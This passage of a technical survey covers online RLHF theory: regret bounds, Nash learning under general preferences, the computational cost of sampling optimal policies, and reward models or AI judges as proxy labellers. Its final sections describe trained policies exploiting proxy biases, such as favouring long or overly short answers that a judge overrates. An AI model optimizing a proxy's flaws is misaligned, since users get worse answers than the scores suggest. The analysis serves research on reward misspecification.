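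Fresh samples become more useful later in training. Once every estimate is within beta of the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, the learner's policies all cover one another well, as in the two-stage method of 2024. Comparisons from those later rounds give a bound on the loss with neither the exponential factor nor D^2.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a related result for a broader model of preferences and for other penalties besides KL. The first response still comes from the greedy policy. The second comes from an exploration policy whose responses must vary in every direction of the d-dimensional feature space. Let C_min be the average squared size of their features in the direction where it is smallest. Regret is then at most of order

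d^4 (log T)^2 / (beta C_min),

leaving out constants that depend on the preference model. The same algorithm also has a square-root bound that does not depend on beta, so its guarantee remains useful when the penalty is weak.

This bound replaces the exponential with a high power of d, the number of features. Because no feature vector is longer than 1, C_min is at most 1/d, so d^4/C_min is at least d^5. That is 100,000 with 10 features and 10 billion with 100.

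Lee and colleagues say that analyses of greedy learners usually need a diversity assumption of this kind. They argue that it is plausible in practice because developers can sample from several language models or at several temperatures. But on a hard problem, those models may all make the same mistakes, which would make C_min very small. The method also relies on the second response for the exploration that a bonus would otherwise provide.

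## 2024 to 2026: Preferences that no reward function can express

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it cannot describe preferences that run in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A win rate of 70% needs a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If A's reward is that much above B's, and B's is that much above C's, then A should beat C about 84% of the time, but it wins only 30%.

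A learner can fit a reward to such labels, but the result depends on which pairs it compared. With equal numbers of all three pairs, maximum likelihood gives every response the same reward. If the data contain no comparisons of C with A, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 1.69, 0.85 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and beta = 0.1, the Gibbs policy then chooses A 99.98% of the time, although people prefer C to A.

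### How common cycles are

A population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when at least three labellers rank n responses at random, the chance of a cycle in their majority votes approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. However, one cycle among many responses may matter little, and real labellers agree more than random ones.

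There is more evidence about AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. This was partly due to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with a stronger judge. It treats transitivity as a sign of a capable judge, especially since there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

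But noise does not explain every cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. After they controlled for wording and order, no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, although for Gemma 3 12B one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

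### A game between two policies

The general preference model drops the reward and allows any win probability P(a beats b) for each pair, as long as P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) add up to 1. Without a reward there may be no best response, so theorists look for a policy that no opponent can beat. For a policy pi and an opponent q, the score is

G(pi, q) = P(pi beats q) - beta KL(pi || pi_ref) + beta KL(q || pi_ref).

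The first player tries to raise the score and the second to lower it, and each incurs a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching policy alone. The game is symmetric, so at equilibrium both players use the same policy, pi_eq, and the score is 1/2.

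Against a fixed opponent, a response's win probability acts as its reward. The best reply is therefore a Gibbs policy, and the equilibrium is the Gibbs policy for playing against itself:

pi_eq(a) is proportional to pi_ref(a) exp(P(a beats pi_eq)/beta).

In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference policy, the solution gives each response probability 1/3. Each response then wins half its comparisons, so the exponential factors are equal and the formula returns the uniform policy for any beta. If the reference probabilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the equilibrium at beta = 0.1 is about 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31. C gains probability because it usually beats A, which has the highest reference probability.

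The same beta has different effects in the game and in the reward problem. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, at beta = 0.5, the reward problem's optimal policy gives the third response 53% of the time, but the game's equilibrium gives it 27% of the time, because win probabilities differ less than the rewards do. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, by Chenlu Ye, Wei Xiong and colleagues, points out that replacing P with its log-odds would remove the difference. Under Bradley-Terry, the game then splits into two reward problems.

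### Loss against the best opponent

A policy's loss is 1/2 minus its score against the opponent that does best against it, with that opponent's own penalty included. Regret is the sum of this loss over rounds.

The loss has an exact formula. A policy that plays itself scores 1/2, so its loss is whatever the opponent gains by switching from the same policy to the best reply. By the shortfall identity, that gain is

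loss(pi) = beta KL(pi || best reply to pi).

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves a lemma of this kind for KL-regularized games. In the cycle with a uniform reference policy and beta = 0.1, the best reply to "always A" gives C 87% of the time, A 12% and B 2%. The loss is 0.1 times -log 0.117, or 0.214. Slightly more than half of the loss is the penalty on "always A" for leaving the reference policy, and the rest is the opponent's gain from exploiting "always A".

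### Finding the equilibrium when preferences are known

Munos and colleagues assume that a preference model has already been learned and ask how to compute its equilibrium. Ordinary self-play, in which a policy keeps improving against its latest version, can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this with two steps per iteration:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. In iteration t, the reference policy's weight is 2/(t + 2).
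2. Raise the probability of responses that tend to beat the mixture, and use the result as the next policy.

After T iterations, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(beta^2 (T + 1)). At beta = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 iterations, which require computation but no new labels. The theorem treats the policy as a table with an entry for every response, so Munos and colleagues use policy gradients for language models.

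Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarization, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for self-play and 14.8% for a model trained only to beat the starting model. They warn that these results do not show that one approach is superior, because the RLHF model used a reward model, the others used a preference model, and the two may differ in quality.

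### Learning the preferences online

In February 2024, Ye and colleagues gave the first guarantees for learning the preferences and the equilibrium together with a KL penalty. They assume that the true preference function belongs to a known class of N functions and that the learner can compute the equilibrium for any function in it. As in the 2023 analysis by Xiong and colleagues, an exploring enhancer accompanies the main agent, which now plays the equilibrium of the current estimate. One of the main agents comes within epsilon of the equilibrium value after about

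d^2 log N / epsilon^2

comparisons, where d is the eluder dimension for preference functions. With the theorem's constants, d = 10, N = 1,000, epsilon = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 20 rounds of about 490,000 comparisons. As in 2023, the number does not depend on beta.

Ye and colleagues also analyse learning from fixed datasets, which is harder in a game than with a reward function because the data must include enough comparisons to evaluate the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. They doubt that real datasets meet this requirement, since they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two Gemma models, one of which might generate the data and the other learn from it.

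Ye and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and ran three rounds of training, with a preference model based on Llama 3 8B as the labeller. They approximated the equilibrium through self-play with IPO, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley-Terry. The enhancer picked the winner of a tournament among four responses. The online model beat offline IPO in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the labeller itself, and had a 17.7% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore made almost no difference offline on AlpacaEval 2, and they did not run online DPO, so the online model's gain may come entirely from fresh data.

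### Logarithmic regret in the game

Wu and colleagues showed that greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret under general preferences. In this setting, greedy sampling draws the first response from the equilibrium of the current estimate. They make the same assumptions as Ye and colleagues.

The loss formula explains the fast rate. The learned policy is the Gibbs policy for each response's estimated probability of beating a response from that same policy, and the best reply to it is the Gibbs policy for the true probabilities. As in the reward problem, the divergence between two such policies is proportional to the square of the estimation error when that error is small. The learner needs accurate estimates for pairs in which both responses are typical of its own policy, but the second response in its data comes from the reference policy. This mismatch can multiply the squared error by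 up to e^(1/beta).

The theorem of Wu and colleagues displays a factor of e^(1/beta), but their full proof gives a much larger one. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reduced it and proved two bounds for the same algorithm. Leaving out smaller terms, the regret is at most of order

(1/beta) e^(1/beta) d log(NT) and (1/beta) e^(3/beta) log T log(NT).

They also gave an optimistic algorithm, GP-UCB, whose regret is at most the smaller of d/beta and the square root of dT, up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the factors that depend on beta.

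| KL coefficient | Wu and colleagues, full factor | Wang and colleagues, bound with d | Wang and colleagues, bound without d | GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,100 | 2.7 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 x 10^8 | 15 | 810 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10^42 | 220,000 | 10^14 | 10 |

At beta = 0.1, even the best greedy bound gives no useful guarantee for training runs of realistic length. Wu and colleagues also improve the offline result, which now requires about 1/epsilon comparisons instead of 1/epsilon^2 and data that cover only one policy.

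### Other penalties

In February 2026, Lee and colleagues removed the exponential factor by assuming more structure. Each response has d known features, and the win probability is

P(a beats b) = sigma(phi(a)^T Theta phi(b)),

where Theta is an unknown matrix with Theta^T = -Theta, so that swapping the responses reverses the preference. Two features are enough for the 70% cycle. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and let the log-odds be 0.978 times the sine of the angle from one response to the other.

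Their main result is that the loss is at most proportional to the squared error in Theta for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. The fast rate is therefore not special to KL. Their greedy-sampling bound, which contains a factor of d^4/C_min, follows from this result. C_min measures how varied the exploration policy's responses are.

A second algorithm explores at random for a while, fits Theta, and then keeps the resulting policy. If Theta has rank 2r, the regret is at most of order

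square root of (rT/beta) / C_min^2,

up to logarithms. This grows faster with T but avoids the factor d^4. C_min is at most 1/d, however, so the bound still contains at least d^2. The theorem also requires at least about r d^5 rounds, or 10 billion with 100 features and r = 1.

### Games with several steps

*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the two players may have different actions and reference policies. The regret counts both players' losses. The learner sees noisy numerical payoffs, which are linear in d known features of each pair of actions.

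In the one-step version, the learner computes the equilibrium of its estimated payoffs and then an optimistic best reply for each player. It tries each optimistic reply against the other player's equilibrium policy. Regret is at most of order

(1/beta) d^2 (log T)^2,

with no exponential factor and no assumption about coverage. The same algorithm has a bound of d times the square root of T, up to logarithms, for weak penalties.

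A Markov game has H steps, and each pair of actions affects the next situation, as in a conversation. The bound becomes (1/beta) d^3 H^7 (log T)^2, up to logarithms of d, and H^7 is ten million for a game with ten steps. Nayak and colleagues also assume that the learner can compute equilibria at every step, and their theorem does not cover win-or-lose labels. For learning from a fixed dataset, *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* finds that the KL penalty is enough without the usual pessimism about uncertain decisions.

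### What users get from an equilibrium

The equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against every opponent q, which means that

P(pi_eq beats q) >= 1/2 + beta [KL(pi_eq || pi_ref) - KL(q || pi_ref)].

The Nash equilibrium policy of the KL-regularized game loses at most half the time to any policy that is at least as close to the starting model. A policy further from the starting model might beat it more often, but its win rate can exceed one half by at most beta times the extra KL divergence.

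Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium also serves a divided population better. Their example has three types of people. The first prefers response 2 to 1, the second 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first type makes up 30.3% of people and the others 34.8% each, response 1 gets the highest fitted reward. A learner that maximizes this reward always gives response 1, although response 2 beats it 65% of the time. The equilibrium without a penalty gives the three responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time, respectively.

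A KL penalty makes this contrast much smaller, because the fitted rewards differ by only about 0.06. With a uniform reference policy and beta = 0.1, the reward-based policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 about 44%, 24% and 32% of the time. At beta = 0.01 it gives response 1 about 95% of the time, so the advantage of the equilibrium depends on a weak penalty.

An equilibrium mixes responses without matching them to people, so someone of the first type is as likely as anyone else to get response 1. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating preferences as a single function can average over consistent rankings that different users would endorse. The same objection applies to the game when P averages over a population. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that response, however strongly the other 49% dislike it.

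## 2025: What it costs to compute the optimal policy

Most of the theorems so far cover the number of comparisons but not the amount of computation, because they assume a policy-improvement oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy of any reward. In March 2025, Foster and colleagues asked how much computation a learner needs without this oracle, when it can only sample from a language model.

The oracle is hard to build because the normalizing constant Z is a sum over every possible response. Writing the response one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem. The Gibbs policy gives the next token with a probability proportional to

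pi_ref(token | text so far) x V(text so far, plus token),

where V is the average of exp(r/beta) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. When beta is small, a few rare, high-reward endings can dominate this average, and a modest number of samples will usually miss them.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the Gibbs policy without computing Z. The learner samples a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r(a) - R)/beta), where R is the highest reward available for the prompt. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, it keeps the first response 13.5% of the time, the second 36.8% and the third always. Overall it keeps 37.8% of samples, so each accepted response takes about 2.6 draws on average. This average always equals the largest ratio of the Gibbs policy to the reference policy, so rejection sampling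 is slow when coverage is poor.

Xiong and colleagues work out a harder case, in which beta = 0.1 and the typical reward (the constant reward that would give the same Z) is 1 below the best. The learner then keeps a fraction e^-10 of its samples, or 0.0045%, so it needs about 22,000 draws for one response and 44,000 for a pair to compare. Practical versions fix the number of candidates and the number to keep, so when acceptance is this low, the kept responses may not follow the Gibbs policy at all.

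The multi-step method lowers beta in stages, each filtering samples from the previous stage's policy. The stages' acceptance rates multiply to e^-10, so with 11 stages the average rate is e^(-10/11), or about 40%. With the three stages used in the experiments, it would be 3.6%.

The saving depends on drawing fresh samples at every stage. If the learner passed the same samples through all 11 filters, only e^-10 of them would survive, as before. The method therefore trains a new model on each stage's survivors and draws the next samples from that model. The 40% figure assumes that each new model reproduces its intermediate Gibbs policy exactly. If one of them stops producing a certain good response, later filtering cannot recover it.

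### Coverage as a limit on running time

Foster and colleagues separately count the responses that the learner has someone rate and the responses that it samples from a model. Ratings are numerical, and policies have the linear softmax form pi_ref exp(theta . phi / beta), normalized. The learner doesn't know a response's features until it has sampled that response. A "weak" sampling oracle lets it sample only from the reference policy, while a "strong" one lets it sample from the policy for any theta.

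Their lower bound holds even with the strong oracle. Let C be the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. In the worst case, a learner must either rate at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

the smallest of exp(beta^2 d/2), exp(1/(2 beta)) and C.

The hard problem has one prompt and one good response, which the reference policy rarely gives. The good response's features point in an unknown direction, and all other responses have features of zero. The learner can sample from the reference policy until it gets the good response, which takes about C draws. It can instead try different values of theta, but a policy rarely gives the good response unless its theta points almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

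At beta = 0.1, with at least 1,000 features and poor coverage, the bound is about 150 samples, ignoring constants. At beta = 0.02, with at least 125,000 features, it is about 70 billion. The number of ratings can still stay small, since XPO needs only about d^2/epsilon^2 of them for linear softmax policies, however poor the coverage. Good exploration can therefore make up for poor coverage in the number of ratings needed, but the learner still has to find the responses worth rating.

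### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few ratings and runs in time polynomial in C. It samples only from the reference policy and has two phases.

1. For each of many prompts, draw pairs of responses from the reference policy. Compute how uncertain the reward gap of each pair is, given the pairs already rated. When a pair exceeds a threshold, have it rated, add it to a collection called the spanner, and go to the next prompt.
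2. In each later round, fit the reward to all the ratings by least squares. Draw one response from the reference policy and another from a modified Gibbs policy of the estimate, and have both rated.

The learner can draw a huge number of responses in the first phase, but few pairs exceed the threshold, because each rated pair reduces the uncertainty in its direction. The size of the spanner depends on d and the threshold, not on how many samples the learner draws. For every pair below the threshold, the estimated gap is accurate to about beta, which is also the target accuracy for the first batch of the two-stage method.

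The modification in the second phase sets the estimated reward gap to zero wherever the spanner leaves it too uncertain. This usually keeps the modified policy's ratio to the reference policy within a constant factor of C. Otherwise, a wrong estimate could give a very rare response a high probability and make rejection sampling extremely slow.

When rewards span a range of R, the algorithm comes within epsilon of the best regularized value after about

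(R^2/beta) d^2 / min(epsilon, beta)

ratings. The number of samples is about C R^2/beta^2 times the square of the number of ratings. With R = 1, d = 10, beta = 0.1, epsilon = 0.01 and C = 100, that is 100,000 ratings and 10^14 samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. If C rises to 10,000, the learner needs a hundred times as many samples but no more ratings.

For epsilon below beta, the number of ratings grows as 1/(beta epsilon), the same fast rate as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. KL-UCB needs a bonus for every possible response, whereas SpannerSampling considers only responses that the starting model produces. SpannerSampling also works with Bradley-Terry comparisons if the learner replaces least squares with a logistic loss, but the number of labels then grows by a factor exponential in R.

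The finished policy takes a lot of computation to use because every answer requires rejection sampling. With C = 100 and 100,000 rounds in the second phase, the algorithm's settings require about 300,000 samples from the reference model per answer. The developer also has to know C in advance to set the rejection threshold.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

SpannerSampling can discard thousands of uninformative responses and request ratings only for the few informative ones. Online DPO, VPO and XPO instead compute a policy by minimizing a loss and then request feedback on whatever that policy produces. Foster and colleagues call this kind of exploration "proper" and prove that, in the worst case, it cannot be efficient in both ratings and computation.

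No proper method can use a number of ratings polynomial in d, 1/beta and 1/epsilon and also run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/beta) and 1/epsilon. SpannerSampling, which is not proper, achieves both. The impossibility proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms.

In the proof, each response encodes a clause of a logical formula, and the true reward weights encode a truth assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Any softmax policy almost always gives one useless response unless its own weights satisfy many clauses, and finding such weights means solving a hard logic problem.

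Xie and colleagues had left open whether XPO's loss could be minimized efficiently. Since XPO needs few labels, the theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can minimize its loss on every linear softmax problem. Online DPO avoids the difficult optimization but can need exponentially many labels. The theorem concerns specially built problems, so it doesn't show that XPO's loss is hard to minimize on ordinary language tasks. It does show that changing the loss can't solve the problem in general, as long as the resulting softmax policy chooses the responses to label.

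### Working token by token

A response can be very rare even if each of its tokens is fairly likely. If the optimal policy gives each of 100 tokens twice the probability that the reference policy does, it gives the whole response 2^100, or about 10^30, times the probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can happen only when beta is below about 0.014. A learner that chooses token by token has to overcome only a factor of 2 at each token.

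Foster and colleagues use this in a second algorithm, MTSS. It works backwards from the last token, fits a softmax policy for each position, and collects partial responses whose continuations are informative. Its running time is polynomial in the largest ratio for a single step, which can be a token or a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. The algorithm has to restart generation from earlier partial responses, which is easy with a language model.

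The result assumes that the optimal policy is linear softmax at every step, which linear rewards do not guarantee. The next-token probabilities depend on V, whose logarithm need not be linear in the features even if the reward is. The other factors in the bound are much larger than those in SpannerSampling's bound. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept.

A developer can instead estimate V directly, by training a model to score partial responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in these scores can build up over a long response. In a simplified version of its example, two tokens are equally good at every position, but the learned V is 10% too high whenever the text ends in the first token. The sampler then picks that token 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Each choice adds about 0.0011 to the KL divergence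 from the optimal policy, so after 1,000 tokens the total is 1.1. At beta = 0.1, this lowers the regularized value by 0.11.

Their algorithm, VGB, reduces the damage by sometimes deleting tokens. At each step of a random walk, it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either adds a token, with weight pi_ref(token) times the V of the longer text, or deletes the last one, with weight equal to the V of the current text. VGB can therefore undo a bad choice that shows up in V one token too late. These weights balance additions against deletions, so in the long run the walk visits complete responses in proportion to their Gibbs probabilities, even if V is wrong for partial ones.

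This requires exact rewards for complete responses. An RLHF learner has these when its target is the Gibbs policy of its own estimated reward, because it can compute that reward for any complete response. If V is also within a constant factor of the true value for every partial response, VGB needs about H^3 steps for a response of H tokens, or about a million steps for 100 tokens, ignoring constants.

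Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on Python test cases written by Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Both VGB and ordinary token-by-token sampling produced valid test cases. VGB had a lower error in the distribution of test case lengths (70, against 92 for ordinary sampling), but ordinary sampling did slightly better on the distribution of data types. VGB usually needed more computation. The theorem does not cover the simplified version of VGB used in the test, which stops at the first complete response.

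Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. They show that if V for a partial response can differ from the average V of its one-step continuations by a factor of 1 + e at each of T steps, any sampler needs at least about (1 + e)^(2T/3) operations in the worst case. Sequential Monte Carlo takes polynomial time when e is at most of order 1/T.

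Their upper bound on the number of parallel responses contains the factor (1 + e)^(6(T - 1)). For 100 steps, this factor is about 370 at e = 0.01 and 4 x 10^24 at e = 0.1, because small step-to-step mismatches can multiply into an enormous total error. VGB tolerates larger mismatches between steps because its theorem limits the total error in V.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-n in place of the oracle

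Developers approximate the oracle with methods that need less computation. PPO and similar policy-gradient methods gradually raise the regularized value under the estimated reward, but a finite training run is not guaranteed to reach the Gibbs policy. Xiong and colleagues also describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to implementation details. PPO often needs a reward model, a value network and a reference model in memory alongside the model being trained.

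DPO reaches the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward if the model can represent that policy, training finds the exact minimum, and the data cover all responses. In 2023 experiments, Xiong and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons typically did not have the highest reward. The highest-reward checkpoint could come later, after two or three passes through the data.

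Best-of-n sampling needs no training, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n - (n - 1)/n. The table shows results for best-of-n on the three-response example with exact rewards. The shortfall is how much lower its regularized value is than the Gibbs policy's.

| n | KL from reference | Upper bound on KL | Shortfall at beta = 0.5 | Shortfall at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
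| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.012 | 0.195 |
| 8 | 1.069 | 1.204 | 0.134 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 1.470 | 1.835 | 0.263 | 0.001 |

Best-of-n is close to the Gibbs policy when n is suitable, but the right n depends on beta and the prompt. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so it treats a tiny improvement in reward like a large one. It also cannot move as far from the reference policy as gradient training. Xiong and colleagues note that PPO can reach a KL divergence above 25. Best-of-n would need an n of at least 200 billion to get that far.

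### How optimization error becomes regret

The shortfall identity shows what these approximations cost. Let pi_hat be the exact Gibbs policy of the estimated reward, pi the policy that training actually produces, and Delta the error in the reward estimate. Then

J(pi_opt) - J(pi) = [J(pi_opt) - J(pi_hat)] + beta KL(pi || pi_hat) + (E_pi[Delta] - E_pi_hat[Delta]).

The first term, which the regret theorems bound, is the loss from imperfect data. The second is the optimization error, which adds to the regret in full. The third is small when both kinds of error are small.

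More comparisons reduce the per-round regret from imperfect data, but not the regret from optimization error. In the earlier estimate for ten responses at beta = 0.1, imperfect data added about 1,120 to total regret over ten million rounds. An optimization error of 0.001 per round would add 10,000. To keep regret logarithmic, the optimization error has to fall about as fast as 1/t, where t is the round.

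Some samplers can reach that accuracy with little computation. The number of steps VGB needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, and Zhu and Lu prove similar growth for a method that proposes whole responses and accepts or rejects each one. In their bound for sequential Monte Carlo, computation grows in proportion to 1/error. No comparable guarantee exists for PPO or DPO on a neural network.

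*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) treats sampling from an unknown Gibbs policy as the learning goal and measures regret by the total KL divergence between the learner's policies and that target. If the divergence is averaged over the learner's own responses, this regret equals the regularized regret divided by beta. The paper extends the analysis beyond optimistic and greedy learners to a form of Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible reward function at random and acts on it. Its guarantees for these methods assume numerical ratings.

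Xiong and colleagues came closest to measuring optimization error on language models when they compared one-step and multi-step rejection sampling. The multi-step version earned a higher reward from the same logged labels, but it also trained on new responses at every stage, so better approximation of the Gibbs policy may explain only part of the gain.

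## 2024 to 2026: Reward models and AI judges in place of human labellers

The theorems assume that every label comes from the people whose preferences the model should serve. Most published work on online RLHF instead uses a proxy labeller, either a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons or a language model acting as a judge. The main reason is cost. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which took 256,000 samples. The paper's longer runs lasted 12,000 steps, which at that rate would need about 1.5 million labels each, roughly as many as Meta collected from people for Llama 2.

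### New responses without new human information

Xiong and colleagues call learning online only if the learner can get new labels from people during training. By this definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though it samples new responses at every step. Their own multi-step rejection sampling is also offline. The reward model was fitted to old comparisons, so its scores for new responses add no information about people beyond what those comparisons contained.

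Labels from a reward model can still help. PPO with a fixed reward model beats fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and RSO, which labels its own samples, beats DPO. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model may generalize better than a policy trained on the same labels, perhaps because judging an answer is easier than writing one. They compare labelling with a reward model to semi-supervised learning, in which a model fitted to a few labelled examples labels many more.

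A proxy labeller trained on other data also brings in outside information. UltraRM-13B, for example, was trained on several public preference datasets. But this information is limited, and once the learner has reproduced the proxy's preferences, further queries add no more of it.

### A reward model as the labeller

*RLHF Workflow* gives a public recipe for this kind of training, with code and data:

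1. Fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to a mixture of open preference datasets.
2. Fine-tune the base version of Llama-3-8B on example answers. The result is the reference policy.
3. Take 20,000 prompts, sample 16 responses to each from the current policy at two temperatures, and score them with the reward model.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and label the first as the winner.
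5. Run DPO on all the pairs so far, with beta = 0.1 and the original reference policy.

The researchers ran three rounds of steps 3 to 5. The table also shows two variations, one with a penalty for long answers and one with UltraRM-13B as the labeller. AI judges produced both scores. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Average answer length |
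|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 10.2 | 5.6 | - |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | - |
| Online, own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Online, own reward model, length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| Online, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

With UltraRM as the labeller, online training scored below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so a worse reward model can cancel the benefit of fresh responses. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, UltraRM picked the better answer in 55.5% of the difficult chat pairs and 62.4% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 65.1% and 86.4% for the recipe's own reward model. UltraRM also had a stronger bias towards long answers, with an average correlation of 0.19 between score and length, against 0.06 for the recipe's model.

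The length penalty raised one benchmark score and lowered the other. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so their scores don't show which version people would prefer.

### A language model as the labeller

Guo and colleagues trained a policy without a reward model. At each training step, their method samples two responses from the current policy, uses a larger language model to judge which is better, and updates the policy with the DPO loss. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two results to reduce position bias. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L.

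Human evaluators preferred the online model to offline DPO in 64% of summarization comparisons and the offline model in 8%, with ties in the rest. The online model also won 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness. It did so without receiving any human labels during this stage, although offline DPO had trained on them.

However, the comparison changes two things at once, since it uses fresh responses and a different labeller. The size of the judge mattered a great deal.

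| Judge during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% |

Another AI model, Gemini Pro, computed these win rates on summarization. When the judge was no larger than the policy, online training lost to offline training on human labels. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* criticizes AI feedback more generally, attributing nearly all of the gain from the reinforcement learning step to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the example answers than to judge the responses.

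Guo and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions. When they asked it to favour helpful and very short answers, the learner's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, and human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5. The learner followed the judge's preferences even where they differed from those of human raters.

### What the theorems guarantee with a proxy

Write r_p for the proxy's reward, pi_p for its Gibbs policy, and Delta = r_p - r for its error relative to the human reward r. If the proxy's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r_p, the theorems apply unchanged, but with r_p in place of r. The learner then converges to pi_p. By the shortfall identity, its remaining loss under human preferences is

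J(pi_opt) - J(pi_p) = beta KL(pi_p || pi_opt).

The equation from the 2023 proof by Xiong and colleagues, with r_p as the estimated reward, gives the same loss in terms of the proxy's error:

J(pi_opt) - J(pi_p) = E_pi_p[Delta] - E_pi_opt[Delta] - beta KL(pi_opt || pi_p).

The first term on the right is how much the proxy overrates the responses of the policy trained on it. The expression does not contain the number of comparisons, so further rounds with the same proxy do not change the loss. Regret under human preferences therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, even if regret under the proxy's preferences grows only logarithmically.

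Suppose the second response in the three-response example is long, and the judge adds 0.8 to its reward for length. The judge's rewards are then 0, 1.3 and 1, while the human rewards are still 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows the policy the learner converges to at each beta.

| KL coefficient | Probability of response 2 | Average reward, judge | Average reward, people | J, people | Best possible J |
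|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.350 | - |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.352 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 0.360 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.52 | 0.409 | 0.840 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.476 | 0.968 |

At beta = 0.5, the loss is 0.153 per round, or about 1,530 over 10,000 rounds. The untrained model loses 0.164 per round, so perfect training on this judge removes only about 6% of that loss.

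A better judge helps much more than extra rounds. Halving the judge's length bonus to 0.4 cuts the loss to 0.038, about a quarter of its previous value, because the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error.

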